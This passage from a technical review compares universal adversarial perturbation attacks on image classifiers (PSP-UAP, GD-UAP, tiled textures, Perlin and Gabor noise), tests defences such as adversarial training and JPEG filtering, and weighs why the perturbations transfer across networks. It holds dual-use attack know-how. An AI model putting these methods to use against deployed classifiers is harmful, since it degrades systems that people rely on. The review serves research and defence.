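| 8 | 36.1 | 43.4 |
| 10 | 45.0 | 56.1 |
| 16 | 67.7 | 81.7 |

PSP-UAP at a bound of 8 is about as strong as TRM-UAP at 10, so raising the bound by two pixel values adds roughly as much strength as two years of new methods. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of single-image attacks, uses a bound of 16, so its success rates are not comparable with those of universal perturbations at 10. A larger bound also makes perturbations easier to see. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns can leave visible artifacts, especially in images with large plain regions.

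Some techniques can improve almost any method. *Texture Re-scalable* (2024) restricts the perturbation to a small tile and repeats it across the image. In tests with four existing methods on eight convolutional networks, this considerably raised the fooling and transfer rates of both data-driven and data-free methods. A gap between two methods may therefore come partly from the scale of the texture each produces, rather than from the images used to build the perturbations.

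### Errors and mismatches in the published tables

Recent papers use different baseline figures for the same method, so the source of a baseline is worth checking before copying it. For GD-UAP on VGG-16, Yan and Tian use the original 63.08%, while Lee and colleagues, in the same year, use the 90.01% from Liu and colleagues' rerun.

Yan and Tian list GD-UAP's 87.02% under AlexNet, although Mopuri and colleagues obtained it on CaffeNet. The two networks are similar enough that this probably matters little, but the comparison no longer uses the same target network.

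Yan and Tian also report results for PD-UA with a noise background in one table and without it in another. The version with noise scores higher on VGG-16 (70.69% against 53.09%) but lower on ResNet-152 (46.39% against 53.51%). PD-UA therefore appears stronger on VGG-16 than on ResNet-152 in the table with noise, but slightly weaker in the table without it.

One of the errors reverses a result. Mopuri and colleagues tested GD-UAP on GoogLeNet with JPEG compression and got fooling rates of 51.22% at quality 75 and 41.84% at quality 50, the setting that discards more detail. Yan and Tian list 41.80% as the rate at quality 75, which makes the 44.51% for their own method, IntriUAP, look better. With the correct figure, IntriUAP is almost seven points worse than GD-UAP in that test. Mopuri and colleagues also seem to have made a copying error, since they report identical fooling rates with and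 without JPEG for VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

A fooling rate, even when copied correctly, does not give the loss of accuracy. In Mopuri and colleagues' tests, GoogLeNet mislabels 30.26% of the clean validation photographs, and GD-UAP changes 71.44% of its labels. If the pattern changed the label of every photograph that was already wrong, the other 41.18 points would come from correctly labelled photographs, which is 59% of them. The share of correct labels spoiled could be anywhere from that 59% up to 100%, which is possible if the pattern mostly left the wrong labels alone.

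Mopuri and colleagues defend the measure as describing the stability of the output, whether or not the output was right, so a poor classifier whose output never changes should count as robust. This is reasonable for studying stability, but someone deciding whether to deploy a classifier also needs to know its accuracy under attack.

Another weakness of the transfer rate is that it depends on how easily the target network's labels change. GD-UAP's pattern from ResNet-152 changed 37.30% of that network's own labels and 38.41% of CaffeNet's. Here, a transfer rate above the white-box rate shows mainly that CaffeNet is easier to fool.

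*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines transfer more strictly for attacks on single images. It takes the images that both networks classified correctly before the attack and on which the attack fooled the surrogate, then measures the share that the target also misclassifies. If a pattern fools the surrogate on 60 such images and the target also fails on 30 of them, the rate is 50%. Applied to universal perturbations, this measure would separate transfer from how well the pattern fools the surrogate. None of the tables compared here uses it.

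### Newer architectures

Lee and colleagues used two 2022 networks, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B and the transformer DeiT3, as both surrogates and targets. The table below gives the fooling rates in percent, with the average on the usual five older networks in the last column.

| Surrogate and method | ConvNeXt-B | DeiT3 | Five older networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, TRM-UAP | 40.71 | 10.10 | 34.67 |
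| ConvNeXt-B, PSP-UAP | 86.57 | 13.94 | 59.49 |
| DeiT3, TRM-UAP | 14.18 | 6.73 | 36.01 |
| DeiT3, PSP-UAP | 19.98 | 9.54 | 43.05 |

PSP-UAP evidently works on ConvNeXt-B, a fairly modern convolutional network, when the attacker has its weights. ConvNeXt-B is also a usable surrogate for attacking older networks. Patterns made on DeiT3 show little sign of transferring to ConvNeXt-B, and Lee and colleagues did not test patterns from the older convolutional networks on ConvNeXt-B or DeiT3.

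DeiT3 is hard to fool in every test. The pattern built on DeiT3 itself changes fewer than 10% of its labels, and random noise alone changes about as many in older networks. There is no noise baseline for DeiT3, so it is unclear whether the attack does better than noise. Oddly, the same pattern changes 43% of the labels in the older networks, which are convolutional.

Lee and colleagues suggest that weak transfer to transformers is inherent to universal perturbations, with or without data. The photograph-based results only partly support this. Khrulkov and Oseledets's singular-vector method reached 26% on a vision transformer in the 2024 retest. That is weak but clearly better than 9.54%, though the two tests used different transformers. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026), which attacks a transformer for 3D vision, also notes that universal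 perturbations designed for convolutional networks are limited against vision transformers.

Transformers do somewhat better as surrogates. DM-UAP used training photographs to build patterns on four of them, and each surrogate's patterns changed between 39.5% and 54.6% of labels on average across the five older networks. PSP-UAP, which uses no photographs, reached 43% with DeiT3 as the surrogate, within that range. The DM-UAP paper reports no attacks on transformers, though, so it doesn't show whether photographs would solve the harder problem of fooling them.

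Single-image attacks are tested much more thoroughly than universal perturbations. The 2026 benchmark tests each single-image attack on four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. Universal perturbations have no comparable shared benchmark, and most of the evidence on them still comes from networks designed before 2018.

### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training adds perturbed images to a network's training set so that the network learns to label them correctly. It is by far the most effective defence in these tests.

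Weng and colleagues built universal perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on versions of the same architecture trained to resist perturbations. The perturbations built with the cosine loss, the strongest loss, changed 94.75% of the ordinary network's labels but only 12.75% of the labels from a version trained against pixel changes of up to 1. That limit must be on the 0–255 scale, since on a 0–1 scale it would allow any image. Training against changes a tenth as large as the attack's therefore stopped most of the attack. Perturbations built by maximizing activations, the usual objective of data-free methods, changed 10.48% of the same resistant network's labels.

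Weng and colleagues optimized those patterns on photographs. The data-free evidence comes from tests in the PSP-UAP supplement on two networks hardened by training on adversarial images made with several other models. A PSP-UAP pattern built on ResNet-152 changed 19.8% of the hardened Inception-v3's labels and 13.1% of the hardened Inception-ResNet-v2's. TRM-UAP changed 17.0% and 11.5%, respectively. For comparison, PSP-UAP patterns built on ResNet-50 changed 42.3% of an ordinary Inception-v3's labels.

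These are all transfer attacks, because the attackers built each pattern on an ordinary network. An attacker with the hardened network's weights could optimize against it directly and would probably do better. The low rates show that existing patterns do not carry over to hardened networks, but an effective pattern could still exist within the bound.

Other kinds of retraining protect much less. Perturbations made with the cosine loss still changed 74.43% of the labels from a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary photographs and photographs repainted in artistic styles to reduce its reliance on texture.

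### JPEG and other image filters

A defence that takes less computation is to filter each image before classifying it, to try to remove the perturbation. The table gives Mopuri and colleagues' results on GoogLeNet. The last two columns are fooling rates, and all figures are percentages.

| Filter | Accuracy on clean images | GD-UAP, range prior | 2016 method, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.74 | 71.44 | 78.5 |
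| Average over ten crops | 70.94 | 54.3 | – |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 67.50 | 51.22 | 42.62 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 64.16 | 41.84 | 31.40 |
| Colour depth cut to 3 bits | 63.20 | 61.34 | 69.62 |
| Bilateral smoothing | 60.28 | 21.50 | 22.74 |
| Median smoothing | 51.78 | 46.98 | 37.02 |

Bilateral smoothing, which blurs an image but is designed to keep its edges sharp, removes most of the perturbation's effect. It also lowers accuracy on clean images by more than nine points, which Mopuri and colleagues consider unacceptable. They conclude that filters protect a network only by making it less accurate. But in their own table, averaging the network's output over ten crops lowered the fooling rate by 17 points and made the network slightly more accurate, though it required ten times the computation.

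The data-free pattern started out weaker than the 2016 pattern but survived JPEG compression better. A rougher comparison suggests something similar for PSP-UAP. JPEG cut its white-box rate on ResNet-152 from 85.65% to 58.61%. In the DM-UAP researchers' tests on the same architecture, two patterns built with photographs, SGA-UAP and DM-UAP, reached 56.6% and 53.7% after JPEG. Those tests were apparently white-box too, because the 93.0% reported on AlexNet is far above DM-UAP's transfer rates to that network. If both groups used similar quality settings, which neither states, the white-box advantage of using photographs disappears after ordinary image compression.

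JPEG compression reduces transfer less than it reduces the white-box rate. It lowered the average rate of the same PSP-UAP pattern from ResNet-152 by 12 points on the other four networks, from 77.7% to 65.4%, compared with 27 points on ResNet-152 itself. It made almost no difference on AlexNet.

Weng and colleagues tested NRP, a purifier network designed to restore the clean image. It reduced the cosine loss's fooling rate on ResNet-50 to 23.19%. The activation loss, which is the objective behind most data-free methods, was much weaker without a defence but reached 46.47% against NRP. No other defence in their comparison gave the activation loss a clear advantage, though they again optimized the patterns on photographs.

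Results for another purifier, DiffPure, are hard to interpret. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model. In the DM-UAP paper's tests, three attacks of very different strength each changed between 36% and 41% of labels on almost every network. The rates may be so similar because they come largely from DiffPure itself, which can change an image's label even without a perturbation. The paper gives no rate for clean images passed through DiffPure, so it is unclear how many of the label changes the perturbations cause.

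## Why they transfer across architectures

A PSP-UAP pattern computed from ResNet-152's weights changes more than three-quarters of the labels given by four other networks, although the optimization never used those networks. Researchers have proposed four explanations for this transfer, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | How it would work | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Shared early filters | Image networks learn similar edge and texture detectors in their first layers, so a pattern that disturbs these in one network disturbs them in others | Attacks aimed at the first layers should transfer best |
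| Dominant texture | The pattern is a strong texture, and late layers respond to it more than to the photograph | The same photographs should resist on every network, and more repeats of the texture should help |
| Less overfitting | Without training photographs, the pattern cannot fit their peculiarities | Data-free patterns should transfer better than patterns built from photographs |
| Shared training data | Surrogate and target learned from the same ImageNet images, so the surrogate's weights reveal what the target learned | Transfer should drop when the target learned from other images |

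Some researchers instead attribute universal perturbations to the geometry of decision boundaries, which curve in similar directions around many images. This explains why one pattern works on many images, but not why different networks would share those directions.

### Stripes, checkerboards and procedural noise

Some perturbations can fool a network even though they are made without a surrogate. Zhang and colleagues tested simple patterns of horizontal lines, vertical lines and checkerboards. They added the same pattern to every image, with a bound of 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, or 25.5 on the 0–255 scale. This is about two and a half times the usual limit.

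They compared the checkerboard with a "no-box" attack published in 2020 by Qizhang Li, Yiwen Guo and Hao Chen. In that attack, the attacker has a few images but cannot inspect or query the target. The attacker trains a substitute model on those images and uses it to compute a separate perturbation for each image. The table gives each ImageNet network's accuracy under attack, in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The last column shows a baseline attack whose substitute model learned from the full training set.

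| Network | Checkerboard | No-box attack, best version | Substitute with full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 3.1 | 18.7 | 24.9 |
| Inception v3 | 34.5 | 33.6 | 51.1 |
| ResNet | 32.6 | 34.7 | 30.3 |
| DenseNet | 14.0 | 26.0 | 27.1 |
| SENet | 50.5 | 42.3 | 43.7 |
| WRN | 39.3 | 33.1 | 33.9 |
| PNASNet | 26.3 | 45.0 | 51.8 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 2.3 | 16.3 | 27.0 |
| Average | 25.3 | 31.2 | 36.2 |

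The checkerboard was stronger than the no-box attack on average, but weaker on three of the eight networks. Average accuracy was 32.3% with vertical lines, 35.9% with horizontal lines and 67.3% with random noise. The structure of a perturbation therefore matters much more than its presence alone.

Zhang and colleagues lowered accuracy with the checkerboard further, to 20.8%, by also removing fine detail from each photograph. The combined change is no longer a single fixed pattern. The filtering also lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 48.1% when it was used with random noise instead of a checkerboard.

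A checkerboard with squares 16 pixels wide, at a bound of 16, produced error rates of 72.8%, 53.4% and 57.1% against an Inception v3 protected by each of three defences. RHP, a universal attack designed to get past defences, reached 70.4%, 45.4% and 43.2%. Outside classification, the drawn patterns roughly halved the average precision of two object detectors and cut the score of DeepLabV3, which assigns a class to every pixel, from 67.4 to 20.3.

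Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, used two functions that computer graphics artists rely on for generating textures. Perlin noise blends random slopes on a grid into a smooth surface S(x, y). Co and colleagues then turned the surface into sharp bands with a sine:

G(x, y) = sin( 2π φ S(x, y) )

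A larger φ produces more bands and makes them thinner. Gabor noise scatters copies of a small striped blob across the image. Each function has only four settings.

Researchers tested 1,000 randomly drawn patterns of each kind of noise on 5,000 ImageNet validation photographs at a bound of 16. They counted every wrong label, including errors the network already made without the noise. Inception v3 mislabels 22.3% of clean photographs. Its median error rate was 27.0% with random noise, 49.1% with Gabor noise and 57.7% with Perlin noise. A typical Perlin pattern must therefore change at least 35% of the labels.

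The next table follows one strong Perlin pattern across five networks. The last is a copy of Inception-ResNet-v2 with adversarial training.

| Network | Error on clean photographs (%) | Error with the pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4 | 86.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9 | 77.4 |
| Inception v3 | 22.3 | 73.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 20.1 | 58.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 20.1 | 45.9 |

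This pattern matches the best result among the 1,000 on Inception v3, so an attacker would have to test patterns on some network to find it. That takes little effort. A search over the four settings using only 50 images found a pattern with 71.4% error on the 5,000 test photographs. (The paper's much higher figure of 98.3% counts an image as fooled if any of the 1,000 patterns works on it.)

Patterns that worked on one network usually worked on the others, with correlations of at least 0.80 between networks. The patterns were made without a surrogate network or any network's weights, so part of the transfer cannot come from information from a surrogate.

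These tests used bounds of 16 and 25.5, so they do not provide a baseline for the usual bound of 10. The best available baseline is the artificial "honeycomb" texture that Liu, Ji and colleagues used as a starting point for PD-UA. Without optimization, it changed between 41% and 44% of labels on GoogLeNet and the two VGG networks, and 23% on ResNet-50. GD-UAP's transfer average of 42% is no better than the texture's rate on GoogLeNet and the VGG networks. PSP-UAP's average of 70% is far higher, so optimizing on a surrogate now improves considerably on the texture alone.

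### Shared early filters

Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, measured how similar the layers of different networks are. For each layer, they averaged the outputs of all filters into one greyscale image. They compared the images from two networks using structural similarity, a score that is based on local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. The table compares three networks with VGG-16.

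| Layer | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The similarity between VGG-16 and the ResNets almost disappears after a few layers. Even in layer 1, averaging the filters' outputs may exaggerate the similarity, since the average output of many edge and colour detectors still looks much like the photograph. Two networks could therefore score as similar even if their individual filters differ.

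Hashemi and colleagues used this result to design an attack that trains a generator on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Its loss combines a term for wrong labels with a term for strong activation in the first layer:

L = −α × cross-entropy( f(x + δ), y ) − (1 − α) × log ‖A₁(x + δ)‖₂

Here f gives the network's class probabilities, y is the true label and A₁ is the averaged output of the first layer. With α = 0 only the first layer counts, and with α = 1 only the label does.

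Exciting the early filters is not enough, since α = 0 changed an average of 7.0% of labels on four networks, about what random noise achieves. The best setting, α = 0.7, changed 91.3%, compared with 84.7% for α = 1. Most of that gain came from VGG-19, where the rate rose from 71.9% to 93.8%. The average gain on the other three networks was 1.4 points, so a single poor run on VGG-19 at α = 1 could account for most of the difference.

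All of those rates are white-box, although the first-layer term was meant to improve transfer. Hashemi and colleagues compared their method's transfer with that of GAP, an earlier generator of similar design. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the fooling rate on VGG-16 was 70.45% for GAP and 86.19% for their method. Their patterns were also stronger in white-box tests, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the first-layer term. They could have answered this by measuring transfer from their own generator with α = 1.

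The transfer results are also asymmetric, which shared filters can't easily explain. Patterns from ResNet-152 changed 86.19% of VGG-16's labels, but patterns from VGG-16 changed only 36.34% of ResNet-152's. Both kinds changed at least 90% of labels on the network they came from. The similarity between the two networks' first layers is the same in either direction, so something deeper in the networks must cause the asymmetry.

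The evidence for other attacks on shallow layers has the same gap. Liu and colleagues say that TRM-UAP transfers well because it leaves out deep layers. To support this, they varied the share of layers in steps of 10%, but they measured only white-box rates. The IntriUAP results with partial access to a network are also white-box. Khrulkov and Oseledets found that early layers gave the strongest patterns, but they too measured this on the network used to build the patterns.

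Procedural noise provides more independent support. Co and colleagues point out that networks trained on photographs learn first-layer filters that look like Gabor stripes and blobs of colour. Their noise also resembles the patterns that Khrulkov and Oseledets computed from early layers. A pattern made of the shapes that early filters detect fooled all five networks. This is compatible with the failure at α = 0, because a layer's total activation can rise without producing any particular shape. An attack may need to excite the early filters in an arrangement that later layers also respond to.

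Patterns built on convolutional networks transfer weakly to vision transformers. In *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) built ordinary patterns on four convolutional networks using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The patterns changed 66% to 94% of the labels on the networks they were built on, but only 14% to 19% on ViT-B/16, a standard transformer. This fits the idea that transfer depends on similar layers. But ViT-B/16, like a convolutional network, starts with linear filters, which it applies to each 16-by-16-pixel patch, so the difference might lie in the later layers.

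### A texture that outweighs the photograph

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the photograph and the pattern each contribute to a network's response at every depth. They gave VGG-16 the photograph x, the perturbation δ and the sum x + δ as three separate inputs. For each layer i they averaged every filter's output over the whole image, which gives a list of numbers kᵢ. They then compared two similarities:

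cos( kᵢ(x), kᵢ(x + δ) ) and cos( kᵢ(δ), kᵢ(x + δ) )

The photograph dominated the network's response to the perturbed image only in the first few layers. After that the pattern dominated, and its lead was largest in the deep layers. A pattern that changes each pixel value by at most 10 out of 255 thus overrides a photograph that uses the full range.

The pattern also dominates the final scores, or logits. It changed 97.4% of VGG-16's labels, and 90.1% of the photographs were labeled "brain coral". The average logits of the perturbed photographs also ranked the classes in nearly the same order as the logits of the pattern alone. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had suggested in 2016 that such a dominant label occupies a large region of the space of images. Zhang and colleagues tested this with random noise strong enough to change 42.7% of labels. Only 0.1% of the photographs were then labeled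 "brain coral", about the share expected if all 1,000 classes were equally likely.

As the optimization went on, the response to the perturbed photographs moved towards the response to the pattern alone, and the fooling rate rose. GD-UAP's patterns behaved similarly, though they dominated the response less in the last few layers.

These measurements all come from the network on which the pattern was built. They explain why the pattern works on many photographs, but they would explain transfer only if the pattern also dominated the late layers of other networks. Zhang and colleagues did not run the layer-by-layer test on a second network, though they did compare which photographs resist the pattern.

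A photograph is resistant if the network gives it the same label after the pattern is added. The table counts the resistant photographs among the 50,000 in the validation set, using a pattern built on each network to test that network. The last column shows the overlap expected if resistance on one network were independent of resistance on the other.

| Networks | Resist on the first | Resist on the second | Resist on both | Expected by chance |
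|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and VGG-16 | 1,748 | 1,309 | 658 | 46 |
| VGG-16 and VGG-19 | 1,309 | 1,816 | 962 | 48 |
| VGG-16 and ResNet-152 | 1,309 | 4,890 | 1,035 | 128 |
| GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 | 4,745 | 4,890 | 2,749 | 464 |

Nearly four-fifths of the photographs that resist the perturbation on VGG-16 also resist it on ResNet-152. Zhang and colleagues found that resistant photographs tend to contain strong edges and repeated patterns. The texture explanation predicts this, since a photograph with a strong texture of its own should be harder for the perturbation to override.

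An alternative explanation is that some photographs are easy to classify, so networks label them with high confidence and only a stronger disturbance changes the label. Zhang and colleagues did not compare resistant photographs with others classified equally confidently. Procedural noise also affects similar photographs on different networks. The correlations of ResNet-50 and VGG-19 with the other models are between 0.56 and 0.81. These figures are probably inflated, because a photograph that several networks mislabel even without noise counts as fooled on all of them.

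If texture causes the label changes, adding more of it should change more labels. Huang and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 pattern that looked like coral in the corners but not in the centre. It changed 80.3% of labels. They cut out a strongly coral-like piece, one-sixteenth of the pattern, and pasted four copies into the centre, which raised the rate to 84.3%.

Their method, TSC-UAP, automates this by optimizing the repeated tile. The table lists average fooling rates, in percent, for ResNet-50, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2. The transfer column shows the average over the 12 pairs of different networks.

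| Tile width in pixels | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 224 (no repeats) | 80.7 | 40.4 |
| 112 | 88.4 | 48.7 |
| 56 | 90.6 | 53.7 |
| 28 | 90.9 | 55.6 |
| 14 | 84.7 | 50.3 |
| 7 | 64.8 | 51.6 |

Huang and colleagues report an average transfer gain of 21.44 points, but they choose the best tile size separately for each pair after seeing the results. With one size for all pairs, the largest gain is about 15 points, which is still substantial.

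Any tiled pattern is also a valid full-size pattern, so full-size optimization could in principle have found it. The gain from tiling means that full-size optimization on 1,000 photographs misses better patterns. It may converge too early, or overfit those photographs or the surrogate.

Huang and colleagues attribute the benefit to "category-specific local textures", such as coral. Their smallest tiles suggest that a fine repeated texture with no obvious class content also transfers. A tile seven pixels wide has 147 free values, too few to show a recognizable part of an object. Compared with a full-size pattern fitted to the surrogate, it lowered the white-box rate by 16 points but raised transfer by 11 points. This result is as much evidence for shared early filters as for dominance in deep layers.

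The texture has to cover most of the image. With 112-pixel tiles, the full pattern changed 87.22% of ResNet-50's labels, but each of its four tiles alone changed only 18.5% to 23.3%. With 56-pixel tiles, the four in the centre changed 33.46%, while four along an edge changed at most 23.55%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the central tiles are more likely to cover the main object.

A full-size pattern built on ViT-B/16, a transformer, changed only 21.43% of that model's own labels, but one made of 112-pixel tiles changed 76.78%. Apart from the full image, 112 pixels is the only tested width that is a multiple of the model's 16-pixel patches, which may be why it worked so much better than the other sizes. With 28-pixel tiles, patterns built on ViT-B/16 changed between 49% and 62% of labels on the four convolutional networks, more than the 37% they changed on ViT-B/16 itself. Transfer from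 a transformer to a convolutional network evidently doesn't require the two to have similar layers.

For data-free patterns, the benefit of tiling is known only from white-box tests. Adding tiling to a rerun of Cosine-UAP raised the average over eight networks by 5.2 points, with GoogLeNet rising from 75.51% to 90.95%.

### What transfers when the pattern has a target

If a pattern transfers because other networks recognize its texture, they should also assign it to the same class. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* tests this by using COCO photographs to build a "sea lion" pattern on each of five networks, then applying each pattern to the other four. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of labels that changed, and the second is the percentage of photographs classified as "sea lion".

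| Applied to | Built on AlexNet | Built on GoogLeNet | Built on VGG-16 | Built on VGG-19 | Built on ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.45 / 49.61 | 53.25 / 0.02 | 53.71 / 0.03 | 53.67 / 0.02 | 54.46 / 0.03 |
| GoogLeNet | 54.77 / 0.01 | 75.47 / 62.06 | 41.26 / 0.02 | 39.78 / 0.02 | 42.43 / 0.07 |
| VGG-16 | 60.43 / 0.13 | 50.51 / 0.17 | 93.62 / 82.90 | 83.40 / 44.53 | 55.05 / 1.63 |
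| VGG-19 | 58.66 / 0.09 | 48.79 / 0.14 | 82.99 / 13.69 | 92.53 / 75.61 | 55.12 / 1.05 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.02 / 0.02 | 34.94 / 0.34 | 36.73 / 0.01 | 35.36 / 0.01 | 80.47 / 70.20 |

The pattern from ResNet-152 made that network label 70% of photographs as sea lions. On VGG-16 it changed 55% of labels, but only 1.6% of photographs were labelled as sea lions. Between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have nearly the same design, the patterns produced the target label for 14% of photographs in one direction and 45% in the other. Across the remaining 18 pairs, the patterns changed an average of 49% of labels but never produced the target label for more than 1.63% of photographs.

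The sea lion features are therefore largely specific to the surrogate. Most other networks are also sensitive enough to the perturbation that their predictions change, but the new prediction depends on the network. The test covers only one target class, and a class with a more distinctive texture might transfer better.

This weakens the texture explanation but does not refute it. A second network could respond strongly to the same texture and assign it to another class, such as "brain coral". If so, one wrong label should dominate on the second network too, but the researchers do not report how its wrong labels were distributed.

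The logits produced by a pattern on different networks had correlations of 0.48 and 0.55 for the two VGG networks and at most 0.36 for all other pairs. When patterns from other networks were applied to ResNet-152, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0, yet the patterns changed 35% to 47% of its labels. A pattern can evidently disrupt a network without producing the same response as on the surrogate.

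Procedural noise also fools networks without pushing most images towards a single label. For about 80% of Perlin patterns, networks assigned the most common label to no more than 10% of the photographs. Co and colleagues take this as a sign that the noise exploits generic low-level features rather than imitating a class. Some patterns favour a few labels, and Perlin noise often led to "brain coral", "maze" and "shower curtain", which all have strong textures.

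### Less to overfit

Mopuri and colleagues list better transfer across datasets among the advantages of data-free methods. They also report in their GD-UAP paper that their objective beats data-dependent ones in black-box attacks, where the attacker has neither the target model nor its training data. The 2016 label-flipping method can do badly on photographs from outside that data. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, think missing data hurts transfer, and argue that earlier data-free patterns transferred poorly because random backgrounds have no semantic content.

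The transfer comparison doesn't support a general advantage for working without data. PSP-UAP transfers better than the best methods that use photographs, but the other data-free methods do worse. Overfitting should also appear as a large drop from the white-box rate to the transfer rate. SGA-UAP and DM-UAP, which use photographs, keep about 67% of their white-box rate in transfer. The data-free methods keep between 61% (IntriUAP) and 78% (PSP-UAP), so some keep less than the methods that use photographs and others keep more.

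Patterns built from 10,000 photographs also transfer better than those built from 500. A pattern can overfit a small sample, and using either more photographs or none at all reduces this problem. A data-free pattern can still overfit the surrogate's weights, as the sea lion patterns did even though their photographs came from outside ImageNet.

Restricting the pattern itself may be a better remedy. A full-size pattern has 150,528 free values, while one made by repeating a 28-pixel tile has 2,352. When Huang and colleagues used ten photographs from ten classes, the full-size pattern changed 22.03% of ResNet-50's labels and the tiled one changed 71.72%. With 100 photographs from a single class, the rates were 22.90% and 87.71%.

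The full-size results may have been poor simply because the pattern had too few gradient steps to develop. Huang and colleagues went through the photographs 20 times in batches of 100, so a run with 100 photographs or fewer would take only 20 steps, compared with 200 for 1,000 photographs. Cosine-UAP, which took 1,000 steps, worked well with 32 photographs and no tiling.

### The same training images

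Nearly all the transfer tests use a surrogate and a target that were both trained on ImageNet. Co and colleagues list the shared training set, similar learning algorithms and the use of convolutions as likely reasons their patterns work on several networks. To separate the effect of the training set from the other two, a test needs a target trained on different images.

In 2017, Mopuri and Garg took universal perturbations built from photographs using networks trained on ImageNet and applied them to networks of the same or nearly the same architecture trained on Places-205, a collection of scenes. The fooling rate fell by 30.05% for CaffeNet, 18.89% for VGG-16 and 24.50% for GoogLeNet, so the perturbations lost much of their effect even though the architecture barely changed.

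Huang and colleagues ran a similar test with Places365. The next table lists those results beside their transfer results within ImageNet, to compare a change of training data with a change of architecture. The figures are fooling rates in percent, and the middle column averages three networks.

| Surrogate and tile width | Other architectures, trained on ImageNet | Same architecture, trained on Places365 |
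|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no repeats | 48.7 | 39.1 |
| ResNet-50, 28 pixels | 72.9 | 40.1 |
| ResNet-50, 7 pixels | 57.0 | 30.4 |
| MobileNet-v2, no repeats | 29.5 | 35.8 |
| MobileNet-v2, 28 pixels | 32.8 | 21.3 |
| MobileNet-v2, 7 pixels | 49.6 | 64.9 |

For ResNet-50, changing the training data weakens the perturbation more than changing the architecture does. The difference is clearest with the 28-pixel tile, which added 24 points on other ImageNet networks but only one point on the ResNet-50 trained on scenes, so this gain seems to depend on ImageNet. MobileNet-v2 doesn't follow this pattern, since its 7-pixel tile worked better on the scene network than on the other ImageNet networks. Two architectures are too few to show whether training data generally matters more than architecture.

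Huang and colleagues also tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel images in ten classes, but some of these figures look unreliable. Shrinking a pattern from 224 to 32 pixels reduces each 7-pixel tile to a single pixel, which leaves an almost uniform tint. That tint changed 6.05% of labels on ResNet-50 but 88.04% on VGG-19. A tint of at most 10 out of 255 should not change that many labels on an ordinary classifier, so either that copy of VGG-19 is extremely fragile or something went wrong in the test.

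The X-ray experiment in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* changed the surrogate's training data instead of the target's. It is only indirect evidence about fixed patterns, but its low fooling rates agree with the ResNet-50 result.

Two other papers report transfer without a shared training set. *Adversarial Attack across Datasets* (2021) describes the ICE attack, which produced similar texture-like noise for images from different datasets and at different resolutions. The researchers added noise computed for one image to images from another dataset, using 1,000 images from each, and report that the noise was universal across datasets and resolutions. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) presents universal perturbations for CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with text, and reports that these perturbations transfer across data, domains, models and tasks.

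A shared training set therefore isn't necessary for transfer, but probably increases it. The procedural noise tests also suggest this. Perlin patterns disrupted YOLO v3, an object detector which the researchers tested on COCO, and three-quarters of them cut its average precision by at least half. But many vision models reuse layers first trained on ImageNet, as Co and colleagues note, so models with different tasks or datasets may still have early filters learned from the same images.

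### An experiment to separate filters, texture and training data

Shared filters and shared training data are hard to separate as causes of transfer because a network learns its filters from its training images. An experiment could separate them by combining the early layers of one network with later layers trained on different images.

Researchers would train two ResNet-50s from scratch, one on ImageNet and one on a scene dataset that shares no images with it. They would then train two hybrids. One would keep the ImageNet network's first layers fixed and train the rest on scenes, while the other would keep the scene network's first layers fixed and train the rest on ImageNet. They would attack all four networks with a data-free pattern built on an ImageNet network with a different architecture, such as VGG-16. Measuring the fooling rate doesn't require correct labels, so the same test photographs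 would work for every network.

A scrambled copy of the pattern would test the role of texture. It would keep the strength of every spatial frequency and orientation, but with the waves shifted at random relative to one another. Early filters would then receive similar edges and stripes overall, while larger shapes such as coral branches would disappear. The scrambled copy might need a looser bound to excite the first layers as strongly as the original.

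| Test | If shared filters cause transfer | If a dominant texture does | If shared training data does |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet first layers, later layers trained on scenes | High fooling rate | High, if the later layers respond to the texture | Low |
| Scene first layers, later layers trained on ImageNet | Low, if the two sets of filters differ | High, if the texture passes through the new filters | High |
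| Scrambled pattern on an ordinary ImageNet network | Almost as high as with the original | Much lower | No clear prediction |

The scene network without transplanted layers would set the lower end of the scale, and the ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 would set the upper end. Every test should also include Perlin noise at the same bound, because a hybrid might be easier to fool with any pattern. If the scene network's filters are nearly identical to the ImageNet network's, the researchers can't use the second hybrid to distinguish the explanations and would need a training set less like photographs, such as X-rays.

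## What hiding the training set protects

If an attacker needs a classifier's training images to build a universal perturbation, the owner can prevent the attack by keeping those images, and any similar ones, secret. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, set out this argument for medical classifiers, whose training images are usually confidential anyway. They doubted the argument and tested it.

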